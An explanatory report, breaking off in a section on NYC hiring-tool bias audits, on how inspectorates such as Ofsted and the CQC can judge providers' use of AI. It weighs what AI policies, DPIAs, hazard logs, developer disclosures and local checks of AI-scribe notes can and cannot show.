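# What counts as evidence of responsible AI use to non-expert inspectors

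## Who inspects the use of AI, and what do they judge?

An inspectorate is a public body that visits organisations and judges whether they serve people safely and well. In England, Ofsted inspects schools, colleges, nurseries and children's social care, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals, GP practices and adult social care. Some private bodies do similar work, such as the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Inspectors have usually taught, nursed or run a care service themselves, but few know machine learning. The organisations they visit, which inspectorates call providers, now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks from reading X-rays to summarising meetings, so inspectors have to judge software without the training to analyse how it works.

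An inspector in a care home for older people might open the record of a resident who has twice gone into hospital with dehydration. Every shift in the past month has a note, written in full sentences and covering drinks offered and taken, mood, skin and sleep. A care worker explains that she speaks a few words into a phone at the end of her shift and an AI tool writes the entry. The inspector can't tell from the page whether somebody watched the resident drink or the tool turned "fine today" into a paragraph that mentions fluids because such paragraphs usually do. An experienced inspector could once treat thin, late or copied notes as a hint that staff were stretched, but with this tool even exhausted night staff can produce tidy notes.

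The scene is invented, but its elements are real. In *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care describes generative AI (software that produces new text or images) that writes care plans, logs daily monitoring and helps audit care plans faster. In principle, the same kind of software could both write a home's records and check them. The department tells homes that care staff must review any care plan AI helped to write, and acknowledges that there is little evidence yet that generative AI can produce truly personalised plans.

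The incentive to use such tools is strong. *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) reports that social workers in a Swindon pilot took an hour and a half to write up an assessment with AI, down from four hours. The department gives no figure for the accuracy of the quicker write-ups. The time saved may all have been typing, or some of it may have been time spent thinking about the case.

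A compliance record is any document that a provider keeps to show that it meets a rule, such as the care home's signed policy on AI notes. Behavioural evidence is what an inspector sees, or a log records, people and systems doing, such as a care worker reading the AI's draft and deleting a sentence about lunch because the resident slept through the meal. Reliability is the extent to which different inspectors reach the same judgement on the same facts. It is low if one inspector reads the month of notes and rates the home good while a colleague rates it inadequate. Validity is the extent to which a judgement matches reality, and it is low if both inspectors rate the home good while the resident goes thirsty. Fluent AI notes probably threaten validity more than reliability, because two inspectors who read the same reassuring page may well agree.

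### Judging a tool and judging its use

Product regulators, such as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in Britain and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, judge the tools themselves. Both regulate medical devices, including software and AI that count as devices, and examine what a tool's developer can show about it. Inspectorates instead judge the provider that bought the tool. The CQC states in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (May 2026) that it does not assess or approve specific technologies.

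The judgement of an AI tool can differ from the judgement of how it is used. Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that finds fractures on X-rays, and the developer tested it properly on adults. The hospital then uses it in the children's ward, where junior doctors on night shifts stop looking at the images themselves. This use is unsafe, even though the regulator's view of the tool may have been sound. Conversely, a mediocre tool may do little harm if staff check everything it produces, although it may not save them any time.

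This division of labour works only where a product regulator exists. Software for finding patterns in school absence is not a medical device, and Britain has no equivalent of the MHRA to approve software for schools. Whether a care-note tool counts as a medical device depends largely on what its developer says it is for. An inspector who encounters such tools often cannot rely on another body's finding that they work.

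### Ofsted's test of sensible decisions

Ofsted set out its position in June 2025 and updated it that October. Its inspectors do not look at AI as a separate part of inspection, and they do not directly evaluate AI tools or their use (Ofsted, 2025). They do not have to look for AI, but they may consider its effect on the outcomes and experiences of children and learners, including when pupils rather than the school are using it. Their reports will mention AI only where it is crucial to a broader decision. Ofsted says it takes this approach because it lacks the evidence to define good use of AI for inspection. Inspectors instead consider whether the provider has made "sensible decisions", as they would with any other tool.

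Ofsted gives two examples, and they call for rather different evidence.

- If a school uses AI to identify the causes of absence, inspectors may consider how that fits into the school's approach to absence. A former head teacher can follow this through to the end. The tool suggests that bus cuts are keeping one group of pupils at home, somebody rings the families, and the suggestion turns out to be right or wrong.
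- If a local authority uses AI to summarise child protection conferences (meetings at which professionals and the family discuss a child's safety), inspectors may want to understand how the authority makes sure that the summaries are accurate. The natural answer is a description of a procedure, for instance that a social worker reads and signs each one. That is a claim about what happens. To test it, the inspector would need a summary and some independent account of the same meeting, and Ofsted leaves open whether inspectors should go that far.

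Ofsted inspectors consider the risks of AI within areas they already cover: data protection, safeguarding, and bias and discrimination. They may ask whether leaders considered these risks when they introduced an AI tool, and whether they have a process for spotting new ones. Ofsted says inspectors evaluate the provider's decision-making and the impact on children, not the tool itself.

Minutes and risk assessments record how decisions were made, but impact is harder to assess because a child's experience of a child protection process depends on much more than the quality of one summary. This suggests that inspectors who are short of time will probably rely mostly on what leaders tell them and have written down. They may also miss unofficial use. Ofsted mentions support staff who use AI to help take case notes, but if inspectors don't have to look for AI, they may learn of this only when someone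 brings it up.

Ofsted has a decent case for caution. It studied 21 schools, colleges and trusts that had taken up AI early, and many of their leaders were rewriting their AI policies as often as monthly, according to Schools Week's *Ofsted reveals how it will inspect schools’ AI use*. A detailed national standard from mid-2025 would have become outdated. Even among these early adopters, some leaders had not yet worked out what success with AI looked like or how to evaluate its impact, so inspectors should not expect much evidence of impact from an average school.

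### How far the firewall comparison holds

Ofsted does not expect inspectors to understand the design of AI software, just as they do not need to understand the programming of a firewall (software that filters network traffic) to evaluate a provider's data security.

Inspectors can often judge how an organisation uses a technology without knowing how the technology works. An inspector checking a school's data security doesn't need to understand code to ask who maintains the firewall, when somebody last tested it, what the school did after its last breach and whether staff share passwords. Technical knowledge might help even less with AI. Someone who understood how a language model works still could not tell, from that alone, whether an AI summary of a social worker's meeting with a family left out something the grandmother said. They would have to compare the summary with what was said in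 the meeting, and a social worker can do that better than an engineer.

Generative AI is harder to test than a firewall. A firewall applies set rules, so a test on Monday is a fair guide to what it will do on Thursday. Generative AI can produce different text from the same input, and each new meeting or resident is a new input, so one good summary is only weak evidence about the next. The CQC also warns that AI can present untrue information authoritatively as fact, and that its mistakes can be difficult to spot, sometimes until after somebody has come to harm. Firewalls can fail silently too, but there are technicians whose job is to test them, and they broadly agree on what a working firewall does. Ofsted, by contrast, says it does not yet have the evidence to say what good use of AI looks like.

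By this comparison, inspectors don't need to know how AI tools are built, but they still need to know how the tools go wrong. An inspector who knows that these tools can invent a plausible detail or quietly leave out an awkward one will ask the care worker to go through last night's note line by line and say where each statement came from. An inspector who thinks of the tool as a kind of firewall may be content to hear that the home has one and that the supplier keeps it up to date.

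### The Care Quality Commission's principles

The CQC has said more than Ofsted about what it expects, and lists eleven principles. AI should support human decisions, not replace them. Providers should tell people what part AI plays in their care and offer a non-digital route to those who need one. Tools should be secure, give accurate results across population groups and meet the relevant standards at purchase. Staff need training, somebody has to be accountable, and there must be a way to report and investigate failures. Providers also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment of the risks that a use of personal data poses to the people concerned. The CQC has more detailed guidance for GP practices.

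None of this is new law. The CQC ties the principles to regulations that it already enforces, and gives these as examples:

- Regulation 9, person-centred care: people get the right information to make choices.
- Regulation 10, dignity and respect: the provider protects privacy and treats everyone fairly.
- Regulation 11, consent: staff who ask for consent know enough about the care or treatment in question.
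- Regulation 12, safe care and treatment: equipment is safe, and AI counts as equipment.
- Regulation 17, good governance: the provider manages risk effectively and monitors outputs.

This arrangement is useful for an inspector without technical training. In the care home with the dehydrated resident, she can ask whether the manager ever compares the notes with the residents' condition, without having to judge the note-writing tool itself. If the manager never does, the home may have a problem under Regulation 17, whether software or a person wrote the notes.

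Human oversight usually means that a person checks what the AI produces and has the time, knowledge and authority to change or reject it. The CQC describes it more loosely, as providers continuously monitoring and evaluating AI outputs and processes. A care home could plausibly claim to meet that description with a running dashboard of error reports, even if nobody reads the individual notes before they enter the record. The Department of Health and Social Care's rule that a member of staff must review each AI-assisted care plan is more demanding and easier to inspect. The CQC does list among the risks that staff may lack the training to check outputs and that oversight can add to their workload.

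Care providers seem unsure what regulators want. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reports on a survey of 26 care leaders for the charity Care England. Most used AI daily and felt at least somewhat confident with it, despite little formal training. They named unclear governance requirements as the greatest obstacle, and many had responded by writing their own policies. The survey is far too small to describe English social care as a whole, but if the pattern is at all common, inspectors will often be reading policies that providers wrote themselves, with no agreed standard to compare them with.

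In November 2026 the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care jointly published something closer to a model, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). The guidance is non-statutory and is mainly for local authorities, although its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care. Inspectors can judge AI use against it, but it gives them no new powers.

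### The CQC's new frameworks are still drafts

The CQC is also rewriting its assessment frameworks, the documents that set out what its inspectors look at and what each rating means. In March 2026 it published four drafts, covering adult social care, mental health care, hospitals, and primary care and community services (CQC, *Our March update*, 2026). It had planned to publish final versions in the summer, but on 27 August it was still piloting the drafts and had not adopted them. It planned further talks with each sector in the autumn (CQC, *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services*).

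The CQC's primary care draft caused some alarm over its treatment of AI. *CQC reveals how it intends to assess GP practices*, an article in the GP magazine Pulse, quotes a description of "outstanding" care in which staff identify, assess and implement innovative approaches, such as AI in clinical care pathways. Azeem Majeed, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, told the magazine that evidence for the benefits of AI tools in primary care is very limited, and that the emphasis might push practices into buying tools that make little difference. The CQC then clarified that the absence or presence of AI "does not predict a specific rating", as Pulse reported in *Use of AI ‘does not predict specific rating’ during inspections, says CQC*.

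The two positions are compatible in principle, because the CQC treats its rating characteristics as an indication and not a checklist. But a practice manager who sees AI mentioned under "outstanding" may still conclude that buying AI would help earn that rating. Majeed's worry seems fair, since a purchase is much easier to show an inspector than an improvement in care.

Other parts of the reform could matter more for AI than the passages that mention it. Chris Badger, the CQC's chief inspector of adult social care, wants inspectors to give 80 per cent of their attention to observation and 20 per cent to governance, according to The Care Home Environment's *CQC to use AI to help cut quality statements*. Inspectors would then rely less on compliance records and more on observed behaviour. In the home with the immaculate notes, an hour in the lounge at teatime would show whether staff help the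 resident to drink, at least on that day. Similarly, the adult social care draft will require providers to demonstrate how they embed and share what they learn from incidents, rather than rely on policies alone, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *CQC consults on a new adult social care assessment framework* (2026).

The CQC is also replacing numerical scores with its inspection teams' professional judgement, according to its *Our initial response to our public consultation*. Respondents stressed that inspectors would need clear guidance, training and calibration to stay consistent, and the CQC has promised guidance, training and quality assurance. More discretion could make judgements of AI use more valid, because an inspector can discount perfect notes that don't match what she saw in the lounge. It could also make them less reliable, because a colleague might be impressed by the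 same notes.

### What EU law asks of organisations that use AI

Ofsted and the CQC apply existing duties to AI, while the European Union has written duties specifically for it. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does not ordinarily govern the work of English schools and care homes, but it will cover a school in Dublin or a hospital in Rotterdam. Its terms can confuse anyone used to inspection, because the Act calls the developer of an AI system the "provider" and the school or hospital that uses it the "deployer".

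The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems for the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, among them education, employment and access to essential services, and also AI that works as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to do the following, among other things:

- use the system according to the developer's instructions;
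- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor how the system operates;
- keep the logs that it generates, where these are under their control, for at least six months.

The logs could matter a good deal to inspectors because they are behavioural evidence that the law requires someone to keep. Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it for most of the purposes in Annex III. They may now reuse relevant parts of their DPIA for this, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

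None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but days before that date an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the deployers' duties sit in section 3. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

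| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in Annex III, including education and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the law firm Cooley gives an even later date, 2 August 2030. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. A tool that drafts care notes does not clearly belong to any of the high-risk groups, so an EU care home that uses one may never have these duties.

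One duty already applies to every deployer, whatever the risk of the system. From February 2025, the Act required organisations to take measures to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. EU legislators concluded that this duty was too strict for some organisations and a particular burden on small ones. Since July 2026, deployers have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. Under the amended Article 4, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

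White & Case advise businesses to keep records of the measures they take to comply with Article 4. A list of who attended which training session would be strong evidence that an organisation has met this duty. But the organisation can comply without ever finding out whether a night carer can spot an invented sentence in a resident's notes.

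## What can documents show about the use of AI?

Like a training attendance list, most paperwork about AI does show something, but usually something narrower than its title suggests. Nine kinds of document come up most often. The costs in the fourth column are rough judgements that assume the person cutting corners has a chatbot.

| Document | What it establishes, if genuine | What it leaves open | Cost of producing it without the work | One check |
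|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Leaders have adopted rules | Whether anyone follows them | Minutes | Ask somebody on shift what the rules stop them doing |
| Inventory of tools | Somebody listed the AI they knew about | Tools that nobody reported | Under an hour | Compare it with a year of software invoices |
| Risk assessment | Somebody wrote down what could go wrong | Whether the safeguards exist | Minutes | Pick one safeguard and ask to see it working |
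| DPIA | The provider has described the personal data involved and the risks to people | Whether the tool's output is accurate | Under an hour, with a template | Ask where the data goes and who deletes it, then read the contract |
| Developer's documentation | What the developer reports having tested, and on whom | Whether the tool works for these patients or pupils | Nothing, because the developer supplies it | Compare the people in the test with the people here |
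| Local validation report (a test on the provider's own cases) | How the tool did on those cases at that time | Later updates, and the cases left out | Hours, if the results have to match real cases | Ask to see three of the cases |
| Training record | Staff attended, or clicked to the end | Whether they can spot an error | Minutes | Ask somebody on the list what mistakes the tool makes |
| Committee minutes | People with authority discussed the tool | Whether the discussion changed anything | Minutes, though backdating is harder if several people received copies | Follow one action to its end |
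| Incident log | Staff noticed and reported these problems | Problems that nobody noticed or reported | Nothing for an empty log, more for a full one | Trace one entry to the record of the person affected |

The documents that are easiest to produce describe what people intend to do. Those that take more work contain facts about what happened, such as the tool's results for forty named pupils or a complaint from a patient's daughter, and an inspector can check those facts against other sources. An empty incident log may only mean that nobody reports incidents, so a log with a dozen routine entries is often more reassuring.

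### Checks that need no technical knowledge

Dates are the easiest place to start. The inspector finds out when staff began to use the tool, from the first invoice or the first AI-written entry in a record, and compares that with the date of the risk assessment. An assessment written before then could have influenced the decision to buy the tool, unlike one written the week after the inspectorate announced its visit. The file's version history, or the email that sent it to the committee, is better evidence of the date than the cover page because it is harder to alter. A late assessment isn't damning in itself. A manager may explain that she assessed the tool when she found out staff were already using it, which is probably very common.

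A document should also fit the tool and the school using it. An inspector can test this by swapping in the names of a different school and product and checking whether any sentence becomes false. For instance, a DPIA for a tool that transcribes meetings with parents should cover what parents say about other people's children. If it would work equally well for a tool that marks spelling tests, nobody has thought carefully about what is said in those meetings.

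Inspectors can probably learn most from a document by asking what the provider did differently because of it. Assessing a real tool tends to reveal something inconvenient, so a genuine assessment usually leads to changes, such as delaying a launch by a month, switching off a feature or leaving out a ward. A provider will occasionally find nothing to change, but if it has assessed ten tools and changed nothing, the assessments were probably a formality.

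Inspectors can ask the person who signed a document to explain it without looking at it. This check favours fluent talkers, and a manager can prepare for it the night before. It is harder to prepare for questions about events, such as which of the risks it describes have come up, who noticed, and what they did about it.

Invoices, licence renewals and the IT contractor's list of installed software are useful because people keep them for reasons unrelated to inspection. If the inventory lists two AI tools and the invoices include five, the provider needs to explain the difference. These records can miss free chatbots, which leave no invoice, and AI features that developers add to software the provider already owns. Staff usually know about both, so the inspector has to ask them as well.

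### What the CQC looks for in GP practices

The CQC's guidance for GP practices (mythbuster 109) probably gives the fullest list of AI evidence from a general inspectorate. Much of it is based on two NHS clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for developers of digital products and DCB0160 for organisations that use them. Each standard requires them to work out how the product could harm a patient, how likely and how severe each harm is, and what to do about it. They record the results in a hazard log and set out the argument and evidence that the product is safe to use in a clinical safety case.

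A developer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each organisation needs its own DCB0160 assessment, as Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. The assessments are separate because the same product, such as a transcription tool, poses different risks in a quiet consulting room than in a clinic where half the patients speak through an interpreter.

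The CQC looks for evidence in these areas:

- Procurement: the practice chose the tool in line with DCB0160 and the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, the NHS's minimum standards for suppliers, and the tool has MHRA registration if it is a medical device.
- Risk assessment: the practice has a hazard log and has completed risk assessments for its AI tools.
- Responsibilities: there is a digital lead and a clinical safety officer, both with relevant training. The safety officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration. A practice that lacks the expertise can seek it from outside.
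- Human oversight: inspectors look for signs of it in audits, a significant incident log or other quality improvement work.
- Learning from errors: staff report problems to the developer and to the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of harm from medicines and devices. They share lessons within the practice and with the local NHS, or through a national reporting service if patients are at risk.
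- Data protection: the practice can show how suppliers protect data, for example through a DPIA, a record of the personal data it processes, cybersecurity arrangements and the NHS's Data Security and Protection Toolkit.
- Consent: patients know that the practice uses AI and can object. A tool that only writes up their own consultation does not need their explicit consent.
- Staff training, non-digital access and bias: the expectations match the CQC's general principles. On bias, the practice should have sought assurance that the risk is being reduced.

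An inspector can look up a tool's MHRA registration in a public database. A tool that influences clinical decisions probably counts as a medical device, and its developer is legally required to know and disclose whether it does. Developers certify devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, themselves, while formal assessment starts at Class IIa. The inspector can also compare the intended use in the product's instructions with what the doctors do with it. If the instructions cover drafting notes but a GP relies on the tool to suggest diagnoses, the registration gives no assurance about that use. Where a tool comes from an NHS procurement list, the CQC lets the practice assume that the developer has met the standards, but the practice must still review the evidence and keep to the tool's intended purpose.

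Nearly everything on the list is a document or a named person. Even for human oversight, inspectors turn first to audits and logs, which are records of checking. They would need usage logs and observation to find out whether a tired GP reads the draft at the end of the day.

The safety standards have been legal requirements since 2012, but the NHS uses many digital products that do not have the required safety cases. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS trusts and commissioning boards. Of these, 178 supplied figures, covering 14,747 deployments of digital products, both AI and other kinds. Among the deployments with details of safety assurance, 17.3 per cent had a safety case under both standards and 70.1 per cent had one under neither. Some organisations did not ask suppliers for DCB0129 documents. Oskrochi and one co-author sell clinical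 safety services, so they have an interest in the NHS doing more of this work, but the figures came from the NHS organisations. In August 2026 the BMJ Group reported on follow-up research by the same team, who said that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance.

The study left out GP practices and social care, so inspectors can't use it to judge what to expect there. It does suggest that missing safety cases are common and don't mark an organisation as unusually reckless. Having a safety case is only moderately reassuring. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the safety cases that organisations reported, and they warn of barely adapted templates, safety cases that nobody updated after the system changed, and others copied whole from another organisation. Clinical safety officers typically qualify after nine to twelve hours of training, much of it online.

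Compliance rates also depend on which systems an organisation counts. Some trusts reported three digital products and others more than a thousand, and one organisation counted only its five core record systems. An organisation that lists its systems more fully needs more safety cases to get a perfect score.

### Tools that never reach the inventory

New York is a recent example of how inventories go wrong. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the state government's use of AI from 2019 to late 2024, looking closely at four agencies. The state had no inventory of its AI, according to GovTech's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. Its AI policy was eight pages long, with two sentences on managing bias. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had determined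 that the policy covered it. None of the four agencies had periodically reviewed its AI for accuracy and bias.

The state then asked its agencies to report their own AI tools, and published the results in December 2025. Zou (2026) found in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported a total of 19 tools. The inventory omitted the facial recognition software that Motor Vehicles has used since 2010. It also omitted the State Police's use of Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats, although the service appears in state contract records and another department reported it. At least seven county social services departments had chatbots that the inventory left out.

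Some of these omissions may have been legitimate, because agencies could ask to withhold tools for privacy or safety reasons and the inventory did not cover purely internal ones. But the head of the technology office told a budget hearing that he guessed the list was smaller than it should be, and his office had not independently checked the entries. The rules were also hard to apply, because agencies had to decide for themselves whether a tool "directly impacts the public", and a tool that sorts grant applications could be classified either way. The state's criminal justice agency funds surveillance technology for local police but doesn't track whether they use AI, and it reported no AI of its own.

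When the state Comptroller first audited New York City's use of AI, in 2023, the buildings department said it had no AI policy because it used no AI. Yet it allowed facade inspectors to use AI tools to find defects and did not require them to report it, according to The Forum, a local newspaper. The Comptroller's follow-up, published on 27 August 2026, found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three earlier recommendations and that agencies still did not agree on what counts as AI, Smart Cities Dive reports. The city still relies on agencies to report their own tools and has no complete inventory, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools. Without an independent count, nobody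 can tell whether that reflects better reporting or more use of AI.

A school or care home is far smaller than a state government, which makes the problem easier, but the same omissions seem likely. A deputy head who has never thought of the timetabling software as AI won't list it, and a care home won't list a note-taking app that agency staff bring themselves. Inspectors can use Zou's method of comparing the inventory with contract records and with what government agencies had announced elsewhere. They can also avoid the argument over definitions by asking staff what they use to write letters, plan lessons or sort referrals, without mentioning AI.

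### What developers disclose

Once a tool is on the list, the next document is often the developer's own. Even for medical devices, the most closely regulated kind of AI that most inspectors will meet, the public part of it is thin. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. A large share of the summaries lacked basic information:

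| Missing from the public summary | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 71.8% |
| Any assessment of bias | 91.3% |
| Demographic characteristics of the people studied | 95.5% |

Only 24 per cent gave the device's sensitivity, which is the share of people with a condition that it detects. Six devices had data from a randomised trial. Almost all the devices were cleared through the 510(k) route, which requires a developer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Devices cleared from 2021 onwards were more likely than earlier ones to have a published bias assessment (19.3 against 2.5 per cent) but less likely to have published safety results (13.4 against 36.8 per cent).

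If a public summary doesn't mention a test, that doesn't prove the developer skipped it, because the FDA may have seen more than it published. But a hospital that relies on the summary can't tell whether anyone tested the tool on patients like its own.

Later figures are not much better. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the condition who correctly test negative), and 15.5 per cent had data on race or ethnicity. In radiology, AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that developers had registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, for 3 of 1,059 cleared devices.

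Developers seem more willing to explain how to connect a product than how they built it. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) rated the public documentation of 14 medical AI products, with scores ranging from 6.4 to 60.9 per cent. All 14 developers specified what data goes into the product and what comes out, but only five gave the locations their training data came from. A hospital in Hull would need those locations to judge whether a product was trained on data from patients similar to its own.

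Outside medicine, a lay reader may struggle even to find the relevant section. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading general-purpose models and 100 model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish alongside a model. They counted 947 different section names, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 of them. A checklist of headings to look for would therefore be of little use to inspectors.

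Inspectors can learn more from what the provider asked the developer. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), voluntary guidance from the American accreditor Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recommends that before buying a tool, hospitals ask how the developer tested it for its intended use, how the developer evaluated relevant biases, and whether the developer is willing to tune or validate it on a sample that represents the place where staff will use it. An email with those questions, and a reply in which the developer admits a weakness, is better evidence that the provider took care than a brochure. The guidance also recommends that hospitals keep testing tools after they go live and regularly update their boards on AI and its outcomes, so board minutes should contain a record.

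Many hospitals do no local testing. The survey figures for American hospitals in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) do not agree well. In one survey, 47.4 per cent of hospitals did not assess accuracy. In another, 70.7 per cent of hospitals that had adopted AI did assess accuracy, and 56.9 per cent assessed bias. On either set of figures, an inspector who asks for a local validation report will often find there isn't one.

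### When a plausible policy costs nothing

An AI policy for a care home used to take somebody a day or two to write, or cost a consultant's fee. A manager can now paste the home's website into a chatbot and have twelve pages a few minutes later, with the home's name, the number of beds and the right regulations. Managers copied policies before chatbots existed, but the copies often showed signs of copying, such as another home's name in the footer. A document that fitted the home was modest evidence that somebody had thought about the home, because making it fit took effort, but it is hardly evidence of that now.

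Inspectorates have published little on what documents can show about AI use. The CQC lists inappropriate use as a risk of AI, with applications for CQC registration as its example, and warns that this can lead to wrong decisions, but it gives no figures. Care 4 Quality's *Why AI-generated policies could put your CQC rating at risk* describes a growing number of care providers using AI to draft policies, procedures and audits ahead of CQC inspections. Care 4 Quality is a compliance consultancy, so it has a commercial reason to worry its readers. If it is right about the audits, they matter more than the policies, because an audit is supposed to report what somebody found by checking, whereas a policy only states intent, whoever drafts it.

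Under its *Supporting documents* (2026), the CQC rejects registration applications from new providers if the accompanying documents contain incorrect or outdated information, or are not relevant to the service. Applicants may use templates, but they must choose one that suits the type of service, complete every section that applies, cite current legislation and make sure that links work. These requirements should catch careless use of AI, since chatbots sometimes cite guidance that doesn't exist or is out of date. They won't catch a manager who corrects the links but doesn't intend to do what the policy describes.

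Inspectors would learn little about whether the work was done by looking for prose that sounds like AI. A conscientious manager who finds writing hard may do all the work and let a chatbot write it up, while a lazy one may copy out an old template by hand without doing the work.

AI has most weakened the check on whether a document names the right tool and setting, because a chatbot will fill in both. Asking about version history, invoices or a changed decision still works fairly well, because a chatbot can't backdate an email in someone's inbox. A chatbot can write a hazard log with twenty realistic entries, but an entry about a particular patient on a particular day has to match that patient's record, and faking the record too is much harder.

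### A GP practice hands over five documents

Suppose that a GP practice has used an AI scribe since March. The tool listens to consultations and drafts the notes, which the GP should correct before saving. An inspector visits in October, and the practice manager gives her five documents:

- an eight-page AI policy, dated February;
- a DPIA, also dated February, on the developer's template;
- the developer's DCB0129 safety case;
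- the practice's own hazard log, with nine entries from March to September;
- a two-page report of a check on 30 notes in June.

The policy requires GPs to read every draft. The inspector can hold the practice to that rule, but she cannot tell from the policy whether GPs follow it. The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) covers where the recordings go and how long the developer keeps them. She can compare it with the contract and ask at reception how patients find out about the tool. The DPIA helps her assess privacy, but it is of little use for judging whether the notes are right.

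The developer's safety case is a required document, and its absence would be a bad sign, but the developer wrote it for all its customers. Independent research can't yet provide the missing evidence. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026), a review of how AI scribes work, concludes that there isn't yet enough evidence for precise claims about how well or how safely specific commercial products perform across different clinical settings. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care in a laboratory, using standard audio files. Its results hold only for the time of testing, because developers keep retraining the software.

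The hazard log and the June check are the strongest evidence. A log entry from 12 April concerns a patient who told her GP she had stopped taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The draft note listed her as still taking it, and the GP missed the error until a pharmacist rang. The practice reported this to the developer, and since May its GPs have read the medication list back to each patient before the patient leaves. The inspector can look for the correction in the patient's record and ask to see the email to the developer. She can then ask a GP who was not involved how he ends a consultation. To make this up, the practice would have had to fake records in two systems and brief its staff.

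For the June check, two GPs kept the audio of 30 consultations, with the patients' agreement, and compared it with the notes. Four notes had errors, and one error could have affected treatment. *Beyond Time Saved* (October 2026) recommends spot checks and side-by-side comparisons like this one as light monitoring until better evidence exists. The inspector can ask to see the four faulty notes and what the GPs did about them.

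She should still be careful with the numbers, because 30 notes is a small sample. As a rule of thumb, if a check of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence), so even 30 perfect notes would have been compatible with an error in one note out of ten. The results would also be flattering if two enthusiasts picked their tidiest appointments, and the developer may have changed the tool since June.

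Even so, these two documents contain bad news about this practice, and the inspector can trace it to other records. The other three could look just the same in a practice where no GP had read a draft since Easter. If the manager had produced only those three, the inspector could have concluded that the practice had no way of knowing whether the scribe was safe, but not that it was unsafe. Having no way of knowing is itself a problem under Regulation 17, which requires providers to monitor outputs.

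## Can an agency without technical staff check a technical audit?

The GP practice with the AI scribe checked its own notes, so the inspector couldn't be sure that the two enthusiasts hadn't picked their best appointments. An independent auditor removes some of that doubt, but then somebody has to check the auditor's work. New York City has tried this since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use software to score or select job applicants to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also handles hidden hotel fees and delivery workers' pay, enforces the law.

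Mayuga (2025), who then led the department, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or in discrimination, and that the city had given it no new resources to fill the gap. Six months later the State Comptroller judged the department's enforcement of the law ineffective.

### What an audit must contain

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify candidates for hiring or promotion, and that "substantially assist" or replace a person's judgement. It applies to jobs based at an office in the city. Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using such a tool on them. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

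The published summary has a fixed list of contents, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its guidance for employers:

- the date of the audit, and the date the employer began to use the tool;
- where the data came from, with an explanation;
- the number of applicants in each category of sex, of race or ethnicity, and of the two combined, with each category's selection rate and impact ratio;
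- the number of applicants whose category is unknown.

Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. They normally work from records of the tool's actual use, which several employers may pool. If there are too few records, they may use test data instead, and the department has set no requirements for that data. The department doesn't approve auditors either. An auditor counts as independent if they don't work for the employer or the tool's developer, had no part in making or using the tool, and have no significant financial interest in either company.

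This law doesn't require an employer to do anything about a bad audit result. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the local one.

### The impact ratio

The central number in every audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the rates are 0.50 and 0.42, and the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. The men's ratio is 1 because their rate is the highest.

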